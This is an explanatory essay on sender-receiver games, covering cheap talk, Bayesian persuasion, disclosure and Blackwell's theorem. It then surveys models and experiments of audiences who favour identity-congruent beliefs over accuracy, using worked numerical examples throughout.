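# Strategic information transmission to audiences who value identity-congruent beliefs over accuracy

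## How do sender-receiver games work when receivers only want to be right?

Strategic information transmission is the part of game theory that studies communication between someone who has information and someone who has to act on it, when the two may want different things. Examples include a broker advising a client, a lobbyist briefing a minister, and a newspaper reporting to its readers. The standard results, many of them from the early 1980s, assume that the listener only wants to make the right decision given the facts. Real audiences often also hold some beliefs partly because those beliefs suit the group they belong to, and a speaker who knows this may choose words accordingly. The standard results come first because they are the baseline for seeing what such an audience changes.

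### The pieces

The Sender (he, by convention) knows the state, a fact the Receiver (she) doesn't know, such as whether a well is contaminated or how much a company is worth. He chooses what to communicate, and she sees his message and then forms a belief or takes an action. Both players' payoffs depend on the state and on what the Receiver does. An audience is a set of Receivers.

The Receiver starts with a prior probability for each state and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior probability after the message. Suppose one well in five is contaminated, and an inspector's test flags 90% of the bad wells and 10% of the clean ones. Out of 100 wells, the test flags 18 of the 20 bad ones and 8 of the 80 clean ones. A flagged well is therefore bad with probability 18/26, or about 0.69, and an unflagged well is bad with probability 2/74, or about 0.03. Weighted by how often they occur (26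 and 74 times in 100), these two posteriors average to 0.2, which is the prior. This holds for any message and any Bayesian Receiver, meaning one who updates by this rule with no pull toward a preferred conclusion, so a Sender can spread out the Receiver's beliefs but can't change their average.

The inspector follows a fixed rule, but a strategic Sender picks whichever message serves him best, and the Receiver knows it. The usual way to solve such a game is to look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), defines by three requirements. In each state, every message the Sender uses must be his best one, given how the Receiver responds. Her response must be best given her posterior. Her posterior must follow from Bayes' rule after any message he uses.

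In a truthful equilibrium, the message reveals the facts and the Receiver believes it. In a pooling equilibrium, the Sender sends the same message whatever the facts, so the Receiver learns nothing and acts on her prior. When messages are free, a pooling equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, always exists. If the Receiver ignores everything the Sender says, he has no reason to say anything informative, and if he says nothing informative, she is right to ignore him. The main question in any particular model is whether a more informative equilibrium also exists.

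### Cheap talk

Cheap talk consists of messages that don't directly affect payoffs, can't be checked and aren't binding. The founding model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its simplest version, the state is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The Receiver picks a number *a* and loses (*a* − θ)², so she wants to match the state exactly. The Sender loses (*a* − θ − *b*)², so he wants her to overshoot by *b*, his bias. For example, a Sender with *b* = 0.1 could be an adviser who would like his client to invest a little more than is good for her.

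Exact reporting can't last here. If the receiver believed every number she heard, the sender would announce 0.5 when the state was 0.4 and get exactly what he wanted. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, he would respond by adding 0.2, and so on.

Vaguer reporting can last. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the Sender reveals, in effect, only which of several intervals the state lies in. With a bias of 0.1 there can be two, "low" and "high", and the cutoff *x* between them comes from a short calculation. On hearing "low" the Receiver picks the middle of the low interval, *x*/2. On hearing "high" she picks (1 + *x*)/2. A Sender whose state sits exactly at the cutoff has to be indifferent between the two, which means that his ideal action, *x* + 0.1, lies halfway between them:

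*x* + 0.1 = (2*x* + 1)/4, so *x* = 0.3.

The Receiver then chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". The low interval is shorter because a low report runs against the Sender's bias, so the Receiver can take it more literally. Three intervals are impossible because Wolitzky's rule for successive cutoffs makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4. Their total length would have to exceed 1.2, but the whole range is only 1.

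Both players gain from more precise communication. The Receiver's expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, if the Sender babbles, and about 0.031 with two intervals. The Sender's expected loss is always hers plus *b*², so he gains exactly as much as she does. He would do better still if she learned the state exactly, but he can't credibly tell her, because in each state he would be tempted to report a higher number, and she knows this.

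Crawford and Sobel concluded that, in general, communication carries more information when the two players' preferences are closer. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof of the interval result, but the theorem still holds. Wolitzky gives an exact condition for full truthfulness when the Receiver has a single best action in each state. In every state, the Sender must like the Receiver's best action for that state at least as much as her best action for any other state.

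A biased Sender can still meet that condition when the states are discrete. In Wolitzky's example, the states are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the bias is 3/16. In state 0 the Sender wants an action of 3/16. He lies because claiming "1/4" leaves him only 1/16 from that action, while the truth leaves him 3/16 away. With a bias of 1/8 or less, the smallest lie overshoots his preferred action by at least as much as the truth undershoots it, so he gains nothing by lying.

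Even a Sender who wants the same thing in every state can sometimes say something useful. In an example Wolitzky borrows from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and earns the same from selling either. The buyer learns nothing if the seller says both are excellent, but can believe him about which is better, because he gains nothing by misranking them. In the example, ranking the goods raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

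### Persuasion with commitment

In persuasion with commitment, also called Bayesian persuasion, the Sender announces a binding reporting rule before he learns the facts. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while a judge wants the just verdict and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must report its outcome honestly.

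With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfectly revealing one, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent get a "guilty" result. A defendant with that result is therefore guilty with probability exactly 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, though she knows that only 30 are guilty and knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way.

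Under Bayes' rule, the judge's posteriors must average to her prior of 0.3. She needs a posterior of at least 0.5 to convict, so she can convict at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time. A trust constraint is a condition under which the Receiver prefers believing a message to ignoring it. The judge's 0.5 threshold is one, and the prosecutor's investigation only just meets it. If the judge acquitted everybody, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right in 70 cases and the prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the information.

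Commitment is a strong assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it with cases where law or procedure supplies it, such as the US rule that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, or the requirement that medical researchers register a trial before enrolling anyone. They also show that no other communication game would give the Sender a larger gain, so their result is a useful upper bound even without commitment. Without commitment the prosecutor would lose his advantage, because he would say "guilty" whatever the results showed, and the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone.

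### Disclosure games

In a disclosure game the Sender may withhold evidence but cannot fake it. If the judge knows that the prosecutor has proof of either guilt or innocence, he shows it when it proves guilt, and she infers innocence when he stays silent. Economists call this effect unravelling. She convicts only the 30 guilty defendants. With the prosecutor's and judge's preferences unchanged, there are no convictions under cheap talk, 60 under commitment and 30 under disclosure.

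Most real communication falls between these protocols. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied Senders who can lie but have reasons not to, such as the risk of an audit, the effort of falsifying the books or a dislike of lying. These Senders almost always exaggerate. Receivers expect this and discount the claims, so a Sender who told the truth would look worse than he is. Reports approach the truth as these deterrents get stronger, and more Senders cluster at the highest claims as they get weaker.

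### Friendly Senders and better information

Suppose now that the Sender's payoff is identical to the Receiver's. In cheap talk, the action she would take if she knew the state is also the one he likes best, so he can't gain by lying and Wolitzky's condition holds everywhere. Shared interests make truth-telling stable, but they don't guarantee it, because babbling is also an equilibrium. In a disclosure game, the Sender has no reason to hide evidence, because doing so can only worsen the Receiver's decision. Under commitment, he reveals everything because that leads to the best decisions on average.

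The arguments for disclosure and commitment both rely on the idea that extra information never makes the Receiver's decisions worse. The statistician David Blackwell proved this in the early 1950s. His theorem counts one source of information as more informative than another if you could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first, as you could produce a blurred photograph from a sharp one. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the first source is more informative in this sense exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker likes it at least as well as the second, whatever her prior and whatever is at stake. One direction is easy to see. The owner of the sharp photograph could always blur it and then do whatever the owner of the blurred one does, so on average she can't do worse. She may gain nothing, as the judge gained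 nothing from the prosecutor's investigation.

Blackwell's comparison has a limit in games because it covers sources that behave the same way whoever is listening, while a strategic Sender adjusts what he says to the channel he has. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) took Crawford and Sobel's model and let each message go astray with some probability. They found that a small amount of noise can improve welfare for almost every level of bias, because a worse channel can make the Sender willing to say more.

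The theorem also holds only under certain conditions on the Receiver. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) includes among them that she must choose the best action afresh at every posterior and that her losses must not depend on the data themselves. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) shows how easily the guarantee fails when she updates badly. His Receiver initially gives the good state a probability of 1/2. She chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that gains 20 in the good state and loses 30 in the bad one, so she should take the risk only if the probability of the good state is above 3/5. A signal then either rules out the good state or raises its probability to 9/16. A Bayesian chooses the safe action either way and gets 0. A Receiver who overreacts and treats 9/16 as 5/8 takes the risk and loses 1.875 on average each time she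 does, whereas without the signal she would have chosen the safe action and got 0.

Underreaction does less damage, but it still breaks the theorem. With Whitmeyer's numbers, a Receiver whose beliefs move only half as far as they should earns 5 on average from a signal that should move her belief to 0 or 3/4. A strictly finer signal, which should move it to 0, 5/8 or 7/8, earns her only about 4.6, because she wrongly plays safe when her belief should be 5/8. Whitmeyer proves that, among updating rules that distort the Bayesian posterior in the same way for every signal, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and strictly helps in some decision.

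Whitmeyer's Receivers still want to be right but update badly. A Receiver who also benefits from holding the belief that suits her group is different. She might apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still prefer not to hear the evidence, because her posterior affects her payoff directly, whatever she decides. A Sender who shares her interests would then have to choose between serving her interest in accuracy and her interest in the group's belief. Which of the results above depend on Receivers wanting to be right?

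## What does it mean to prefer an identity-congruent belief?

An identity-congruent belief fits or flatters a person's group, whether or not it is true. To work out how a preference for such beliefs changes the standard results, one has to specify what the Receiver gains from them and whether that gain affects only what she says or also how she interprets evidence. Economists and political scientists have modeled the preference in several ways. The models' predictions are often similar when the evidence is mixed but can differ sharply when it is overwhelming.

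### Why someone might have this preference

The legal scholar Dan Kahan summarizes the argument in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is politically motivated reasoning rational?*. Nothing an ordinary citizen does as a consumer, a voter or a participant in public debate will noticeably change the climate, so a mistaken belief about climate change does her almost no harm. But if the people she lives and works with treat a position on climate change as a sign of belonging to their group, she can lose friends and business by dissenting.

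Suppose the wrong climate policy would cost her $100,000 over her lifetime, and her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding which policy wins. Voting on a false belief then costs her one cent on average, much less than losing a single customer would.

Accuracy matters more to the individual when a belief guides a private decision. Someone who drinks from her own well bears the full consequences of a wrong belief about whether it is contaminated. So the argument applies to questions on which a person's group has taken a side and which she can't affect alone. It also concerns only individual incentives. If everybody reasons this way, the electorate is slower to recognise real dangers, but no single member gains by reasoning differently. Kahan calls this a tragedy of the commons in science communication.

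The argument has a weak step. The group can only reward what she says, so she could keep an accurate belief and recite the group's line. Kahan answers that the most credible way to show that you hold a belief is to hold it. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, a survey of the economics of motivated beliefs, report a similar hypothesis from evolutionary biology, that humans may have evolved self-deception because people who have convinced themselves are better at convincing others. This is plausible, but some people do just recite the line, which is one reason why some models put the identity payoff on the statement and others put it on the belief.

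Bénabou and Tirole's account covers more than politics. They treat beliefs as goods that people consume and invest in, usually by implicitly trading accuracy against desirability. Some beliefs feel good to hold, and others are useful, as confidence is to someone starting a long project. The motives they list include social identity, moral self-esteem and the wish to reduce anxiety. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) adds that revising a belief can itself look disloyal, so people can be penalized for changing their minds as well as for holding the unpopular view.

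These accounts take the group as given, but economists have also modelled how people come to belong to one. *On The Role of Social Identity in the Market for (Mis)information* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2022) summarises two such models. In Akerlof and Kranton's model, the payoff from an action depends on which identity a person has chosen. In Shayo's, people weigh the status they would get from identifying with a group against how distant they feel from it. Someone who can choose her group can also respond to bad news about it by believing the news and leaving. Hebbar and Langbort fix each Receiver's group in advance, so Receivers in their model can't leave.

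### Two things it is easily confused with

Confirmation bias is the tendency to credit evidence that fits what one already thinks. Most members of a group already hold its beliefs, so group loyalty and confirmation bias usually lead to the same behaviour. Kahan (2016) argues that the correlation between a partisan's prior belief and her reading of new evidence is spurious, because her group identity causes both.

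Confirmation bias and party loyalty can have opposite effects on people who disagree with their own side. Suppose a Republican thinks that crime in the United States rose under Trump, then reads that it fell. Confirmation bias would make her doubt the report, while party loyalty would make her welcome it. Bénabou and Tirole apply the same test to beliefs about oneself. If someone insecure about her skill gets ambiguous feedback, confirmation bias should reinforce her low opinion of it. They report that this is rare and occurs mainly in clinically depressed people, while the great majority find a way to read the evidence favourably.

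In Bayes' rule, the weight of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A flag from the well inspector's test has a ratio of 90% to 10%, or 9. A truth-seeker works out this ratio without regard to her existing opinions. In confirmation bias, her prior belief influences the ratio she assigns. In politically motivated reasoning, as the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* uses the term, her political group's position influences it.

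Wishful thinking is the tendency to expect the outcome one would like. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2022) models a Receiver who enjoys looking forward to a high payoff and biases her beliefs towards it. The paper lists the need to belong to a particular identity as a separate motive, and the two motives can conflict when there is bad news about rivals. For the experiments in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) listed political questions with the answer that each US party's supporters would like to be true. On his list, Democrats have a motive to believe that unemployment got worse under Trump. But a Democrat with an insecure job would be better off if unemployment had fallen, so wishful thinking would push her towards believing that it had.

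Hebbar and Langbort's model contains the same conflict. Their Receivers judge whether a politician is corrupt, and all of them gain if he is honest, whichever party he belongs to. That gain depends on what he did, not on what anyone thinks of him, so it does not affect a Receiver's judgment, and Hebbar and Langbort drop it from the model. They keep the identity payoff, which makes it unpleasant to think well of the other party's politician.

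### A payoff for the answer she gives

Suppose applying Bayes' rule to the evidence gives a probability of 0.4 to a claim that flatters the Receiver's group, such as "our candidate didn't take the money". Her response depends on how the model represents her loyalty to the group.

In the simplest version she must either endorse the claim or reject it, and she gets a payoff for the answer. She earns *A*, her accuracy weight, if her answer is right, and *S*, her identity payoff, if she endorses the claim, whether or not it is true. With a Bayesian probability *p* that the claim is true, endorsing earns her *pA* + *S* on average and rejecting earns her (1 − *p*)*A*. She endorses it if

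*S* ≥ (1 − 2*p*)*A*.

At *p* = 0.4 the right-hand side is 0.2*A*, so she endorses the claim once the identity payoff is at least a fifth of the accuracy weight. Hebbar and Langbort use this form to study how one news source can keep the trust of two rival groups. They write the identity payoff as a penalty for the disloyal answer, which gives the same condition. Her private probability is still 0.4, but she has lowered her standard of proof from 1/2 to 1/2 − *S*/(2*A*). If *S* is as large as *A*, the standard falls to zero and she endorses the claim even when she knows it is false.

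Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, proposes a closely related model. His agent computes the Bayesian posterior, then chooses the single conclusion with the highest sum of two terms: the logarithm of its posterior probability, and a value *v* for how much she would like it to be true. She endorses the claim in the example if *v* is at least ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Little doesn't assume that people do this calculation consciously. In one interpretation he offers, they reason properly at first but later remember only the conclusion. He also proves that, when accuracy and desirability favor different conclusions, putting more weight on accuracy leads to a more plausible conclusion that the agent likes less.

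### A payoff from the belief itself

In other models the Receiver's payoff depends directly on her posterior, and she still updates by Bayes' rule, so her belief stays at 0.4. If her identity payoff is proportional to her belief, she gets 0.4*S*, whereas certainty that her candidate was innocent would have given her all of *S*. She can't choose to believe more, so she can control her belief only through what she hears.

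Whether she wants to hear more depends on the shape of this payoff. If the payoff is exactly proportional to her belief, information doesn't change it on average, because a Bayesian's posteriors average to her prior. Salonia (2025) points out in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* that a researcher therefore can't use such a person's choices between sources of information to learn which beliefs she would like to hold.

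Now suppose that she gets the payoff *S* only while she thinks the claim is more likely true than not. She starts by giving it a probability of 0.6, and a free report will move her to 0.4 or 0.8 with equal chances. If she reads it, she has a one-half chance of losing *S*, so she refuses unless the better decisions it allows are worth more than *S*/2 to her. If she instead starts at 0.4 and the report will move her to 0.2 or 0.6, she reads it because she might gain *S* and has no payoff to lose. So Blackwell's theorem fails for her when she starts at 0.6, even though she updates perfectly.

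Bénabou and Tirole use the term "strategic ignorance" for refusing information. Their example is people at risk of Huntington's disease or HIV who decline a free, accurate and anonymous test. The test would tell them about their own prospects rather than their group, but the mechanism is the same.

### A distorted belief

The remaining models let the Receiver's belief itself depart from what Bayes' rule prescribes, which Bénabou and Tirole call reality denial. If false beliefs harmed her only through bad decisions, then on questions like climate policy, where her decisions make no difference, she would become certain of whatever she prefers to believe. To prevent this, Augias and Barreto's model and Thaler's both add a penalty for departing from the evidence, but they measure the departure differently.

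Thaler, who uses the model to study whether Senders tell such Receivers the truth, takes an accuracy payoff that falls with the square of the error. If the Receiver holds belief *a* when the Bayesian probability is *p*, her expected accuracy loss is (*a* − *p*)², plus an amount she can't affect. She also gains λ*a* from believing the flattering claim. She balances the two at

*a* = *p* + λ/2,

with *a* capped at 0 and 1. Loyalty shifts every belief by the same amount. With λ = 0.3 the shift is 0.15, so evidence worth 0.4 leaves her at 0.55.

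Augias and Barreto, who study a persuader facing a wishful audience, measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes-or-no claim, the cost of holding belief *q* when the Bayesian probability is *p* is

(1/ρ) [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))],

where a larger ρ means that she distorts her beliefs more easily. They prove that the Receiver's best belief reweights each state in proportion to exp(ρ × her payoff in that state). In their model the payoffs come from outcomes, so the distortion depends on which action she plans to take. Putting in an identity payoff instead is a step beyond their paper, but a short one. Let the Receiver gain *Sq* from holding belief *q*, whatever she does. At her best belief, a small increase in *q* adds as much to this gain as it does to the cost:

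*S* = (1/ρ) [ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))].

Rearranging gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*), where *k* = exp(ρ*S*).

Loyalty multiplies the odds a person assigns to an identity-congruent claim by a constant. If the evidence alone justifies a probability of 0.4, the odds in favour of the claim are 2 to 3. A constant of 3 raises them to 2 to 1, so the person believes the claim with a probability of 0.67.

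Bayes' rule also multiplies the odds, by the likelihood ratio of the message. The result is therefore the same whether a loyal Receiver multiplies by *k* before or after she updates on the message. If her prior is 0.25 and her factor is 3, she reaches the same belief as an impartial Receiver with a prior of 0.5, whatever evidence they both see.

If the evidence is conclusive, the odds are zero or infinite, and multiplying them by 3 does not change them. The fixed shift still applies. The table compares a shift of 0.15 with a factor of 3.

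| Bayesian probability | Belief after the fixed shift | Belief after the odds factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two penalties for inaccuracy explain the difference. Assigning a probability of 0.15 to something the evidence has ruled out adds an expected squared error of only 0.0225, which the identity payoff easily outweighs. The Kullback–Leibler penalty for giving any weight to something impossible is infinite. Neither result clearly describes how people form beliefs. The odds factor can't describe someone who keeps a belief after accepting that the evidence has disproved it, and the fixed shift makes a loyal partisan completely certain when the evidence supports a probability of only 0.85, which seems too early.

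Little's model falls between the two when the question is one of degree, such as how well a politician has performed. If an agent's posterior is normal and she always prefers a slightly higher answer, his formula implies that she raises her conclusion by an amount proportional to the posterior's variance. The shift is fixed for a given variance, but it shrinks towards zero as evidence accumulates.

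### When and where the distortion enters

The odds factor acts like a different prior only if it enters once. In Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the motive enters each time a person reads a piece of news, as though she had received an extra signal in favour of what she would like to believe. The difference grows with the amount of evidence. Suppose a Receiver starts with a belief of 0.5 in the group's claim and sees five independent pieces of evidence against it, each of which should halve the odds. An impartial reader ends at 0.03. A Receiver who applies a factor of 3 once ends at 0.09, still close to the impartial reader. A Receiver who applies it to every piece multiplies the odds by 1.5 each time and ends at 0.88, so each piece of contrary evidence makes her surer of the claim.

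The distortion also spreads to beliefs she has no stake in. Little calls these auxiliary beliefs, as opposed to the core beliefs that people care about, and gives the example of a newspaper that accuses a politician of abusing her office. Some illustrative numbers, combined with the odds factor, show how the distortion spreads. A reader initially thinks the politician is equally likely to be clean or corrupt. She also thinks one newspaper in five is biased and would accuse this politician regardless, while fair newspapers accuse only the corrupt. In 100 such cases there would be 60 accusations: 10 by biased papers against clean politicians, 10 by biased papers against corrupt ones, and 40 by fair papers against corrupt ones. After an accusation, an impartial reader therefore thinks the politician is clean with probability 1/6 and the paper is biased with probability 1/3.

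A supporter with an odds factor of 3 gives the 10 clean cases triple weight. Her probability that the politician is clean rises to 30/80, or 0.375, and her probability that the paper is biased rises to 40/80, or 0.5. She doesn't care about the paper, but she can't think better of the politician without thinking worse of the paper. So a Sender who reports unwelcome facts to a loyal audience can lose credibility even if nobody in that audience has anything against him.

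Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, adds that the size of the distortion may depend on how a person handles competing explanations of the same facts. If she averages over them, her belief shifts gradually, but if she adopts whichever seems to fit best, she may switch explanations and her belief may jump. Qiao's laboratory experiment tested this with money rather than loyalty as the motive. Paying participants more if one of two urns had been selected raised their reported belief in that urn by 8.4 percentage points among those who picked the best-fitting explanation, and by 0.5 points among those who averaged.

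### Telling the models apart

Salonia also considers a Receiver who knows which belief the evidence supports but is tempted to act on the one she would like to hold. This Receiver maximises a weighted average of her expected payoffs under the two beliefs. If her tastes over outcomes stay fixed, this is equivalent to acting on a belief between the two. With equal weights on 0.4 and 0.67, she behaves as if the probability were 0.53, so she would bet on her candidate's innocence at even odds.

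An observer who saw only that bet couldn't tell whether she had a lower standard of proof, a distorted belief or an unusual prior. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, Little proves that, in a model combining accuracy and directional motives, every person with directional motives has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone without those motives who would hold the same beliefs after any signal. Under that model, comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to the same news therefore can't show that either side is reasoning from loyalty.

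This result does not apply to Thaler's fixed shift, because no prior would lead a Bayesian to hold a belief of 0.15 in something she accepts as disproved. Thaler notes that truthful equilibria in his Sender-Receiver game survive when Receivers merely have different priors but can fail when they are motivated. If an odds factor replaced his shift, a Receiver who fully trusted the Sender would treat his message as conclusive, and the factor would not change her belief.

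To detect the preference, a researcher has to vary the motive while keeping the prior and the evidence the same. This is easy with money, and Qiao did it by changing what each urn was worth. Researchers can't randomly assign party loyalty, so those who study identity need another way to separate what people want to believe from what they already believed.

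## Do real audiences trade accuracy for identity?

Partisans bias their factual beliefs towards their party, but the bias is small in the experiments that isolate it best. Studies that find larger effects usually do not rule out other explanations, such as honest differences in prior beliefs or in whom people trusted.

### A message that should change nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler got around the problem of differing priors by basing each message on the reader's own prior. He asked people factual questions with numerical answers. One question gave the US murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, 54 per million, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. Each subject gave her median, the number she thought the truth was equally likely to lie above or below. A computer then showed her a message that placed the answer either above or below her median. The message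 came from one of two sources, picked at random. True News always sent the correct message, and Fake News always sent the wrong one. Without knowing the source, she had to give the probability that it was True News.

Suppose she guessed 50 and the message places the answer higher. True News sends that message if the answer is above 50, which by her own account has a probability of 1/2. Fake News sends it if the answer is below 50, which also has a probability of 1/2. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a Bayesian would trust this message exactly as much as the opposite one, whatever she thinks about crime. The same goes for people who update too timidly or cling to their first impression of the sources, because those habits affect both messages equally. But someone who would like to believe that crime rose under Obama has a reason to credit "higher" more than "lower". (The true figure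 was 53.)

Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 with American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Of the 987 who passed his attention checks, 897 preferred one of the two main parties. Across nine political topics, these 897 rated a message that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true, on average, than one that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics. They rated messages that suited their party about 4 points more likely to be true than messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, and messages that didn't suit it about 5 points less likely. The gap between the two kinds of political message was about 4 points for people who barely preferred one party and about 14 for people who rated their own party 100 and the other 0.

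Subjects also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. Fake News always pushes people further in the direction of their error, and on political questions people tend to err in the direction they like. Fake News had no such advantage on the neutral questions. Thaler let half of the subjects guess again after the message, and they followed friendly messages more readily than unfriendly ones. They were also more likely to move away from the average guess than towards it, so opinions spread apart after messages that contained no information.

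The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In 2019 Thaler repeated the experiment with 1,050 new subjects. The gap was 7.1 points on the questions he had left unchanged and 3.5 points on those he had added or reworded. Three of the original topics, including crime under Obama, no longer showed a statistically significant gap when tested individually.

Thaler paid subjects only a little for accuracy. They earned points that raised their chance of winning a $10 bonus, under a scoring rule that made honest answers the most profitable. A subject who believed 50% and reported 55% gave up a quarter of a point on average, worth at most a quarter of a cent. She could therefore cheer for her party almost for free, and Thaler cites evidence that people sometimes give up payment to make a political statement. He replies that a subject who was only cheering would already have shaded her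 first guess and would have had no reason to move further in the same direction, yet subjects did move further. The evidence for this reply was weaker in the replication, where the gap between how readily subjects followed friendly and unfriendly messages fell by about two-thirds, to the edge of statistical significance. The models with an accuracy weight predict that higher pay would narrow the gap, but Thaler kept the pay fixed, so we can't tell from his data by how much.

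### The same behaviour without the motive

Most other evidence on partisan reasoning can't distinguish directional motives from different priors, because both can explain the same observations, as Little proved in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. This holds even when people have beliefs about several related questions and when evidence arrives over time, so more data of the same kind doesn't separate the two. For the same reason, sceptics of motivated reasoning can't show that a partisan had no motive by finding a prior that would make her reaction rational.

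The first of two experiments in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) shows how easily the ambiguity arises. The experimenters gave 1,500 Democrats and Republicans six real propositions from recent state ballots, including one to bring ranked-choice voting to Colorado. Because every proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, they could truthfully show a participant two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse. They also showed the participant a short reason for or against the measure.

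Participants rated reasons that fitted their view as about 10 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. Seeing their own party's politicians in favour of a measure, rather than the other party's, raised their stated chance of voting for it by about 12 points. Seeing a reason for the measure, rather than one against it, raised that chance by about 5 points. Results like these need not be signs of motivated reasoning, although many researchers have taken them that way. A Democrat who sincerely thinks that Democratic politicians tend to back good policies should treat their endorsement as evidence and be suspicious of an argument that contradicts it.

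Differences in trust can keep even rational people in permanent disagreement. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) studies a cheap talk game in which Receivers are unsure of both the state and the Sender's type. One type of Sender wants Receivers to take the wrong action, and he sends the messages a good Sender would send if the state were different.

More messages don't resolve disagreement between Receivers who differ in how much they trust the Sender. Suppose an honest Sender's reports about a policy are right 80% of the time and a malicious Sender's are wrong 80% of the time. If 800 of a thousand reports say that the policy works, either the Sender is honest and the policy works or he is malicious and it fails, and both explanations fit the reports equally well. Two Receivers who began with no opinion about the policy, but who gave the Sender a 0.9 and a 0.3 chance of being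 honest, now think that it works with probability 0.9 and 0.3. Further reports will not bring them closer. Cheng and Hsiaw find that letting Receivers check the facts of each message doesn't limit this kind of deception.

So two groups can see the same evidence and disagree permanently even if nobody in either group cares about identity. This can't explain Thaler's gap, because a computer chose the source and any doubts about the sources applied equally to both messages. The exception would be a subject who took "Fake News" to mean a source biased against her own party, because she would learn more from friendly messages than from unfriendly ones she rated equally credible. Thaler checked for this and found no clear difference, though he says the data are too imprecise to rule out a few such subjects.

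### Designs that separate them

Little and Nunnari get around the problem by using the fact that the order in which a Bayesian sees two pieces of evidence doesn't affect her final belief. But a loyal partisan who already knows her party's position can dismiss an awkward argument as she reads it. If she learns the position only afterwards, she has already absorbed the argument. The endorsement should therefore affect her more when it comes first.

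Little and Nunnari randomised the order and found no such difference. The estimate was slightly negative, and the data ruled out an extra effect of more than about one point. Seeing the endorsement first also did not make participants better at remembering reasons that suited their party.

The second experiment, with another 1,500 people, left out the parties and randomly assigned each participant to write an argument for or against the measure, with a bonus for being persuasive. Among those who learned their side only after reading four pieces of information, people assigned to argue in favour ended up about 7 points more favourable than people assigned to argue against. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was about 12 points. Roughly half of the extra 5 points arose during the reading, before participants had written anything.

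Different priors can't explain this order effect, because participants were randomly assigned a side to argue. Little and Nunnari infer that having to argue distorts people's reading more than partisanship does, and they suspect that politicians and activists are more prone to this distortion than ordinary voters. But the partisan half of the comparison is limited, because they needed propositions on which neither party had a fixed position, and voters have the least identity at stake on those questions.

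Little and Nunnari acknowledge that the order test also can't detect loyalty that multiplies the odds only once, as an unusual prior would, because the order of the evidence then makes no difference. Thaler's test has the same limitation. If loyalty had distorted a subject's belief only before the experiment began, her stated median would already have included the distortion, and she would have found both messages equally credible. His gap measures only the distortion added with each new message, which is the more damaging kind.

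Another approach is to create the identity in the laboratory. *Novel Social Identities Shape Belief in True and False Information* reports three experiments with 1,459 people whom the researchers divided into arbitrary groups. In the first, participants were more likely to trust statements that their own group endorsed, and therefore to believe them. Random assignment rules out prior differences in knowledge between the groups as an explanation. But participants may have believed these statements because they sincerely expected their own group to be honest, not because they valued identity over accuracy. Loyalty to a new group may also be much weaker than a lifelong attachment to a party.

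Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions*, looked for motivated reasoning by giving one group a fact relevant to a political value judgement and asking for their judgement. They asked another group what their judgement would be if the same fact were true. According to Little and Nunnari's summary, people moved less in response to the real fact, particularly when it was unwelcome. The hypothetical answers are a useful benchmark because the two groups have similar priors. But the second group had to assume the fact was true, while the first could doubt it, so part of the difference may be ordinary scepticism.

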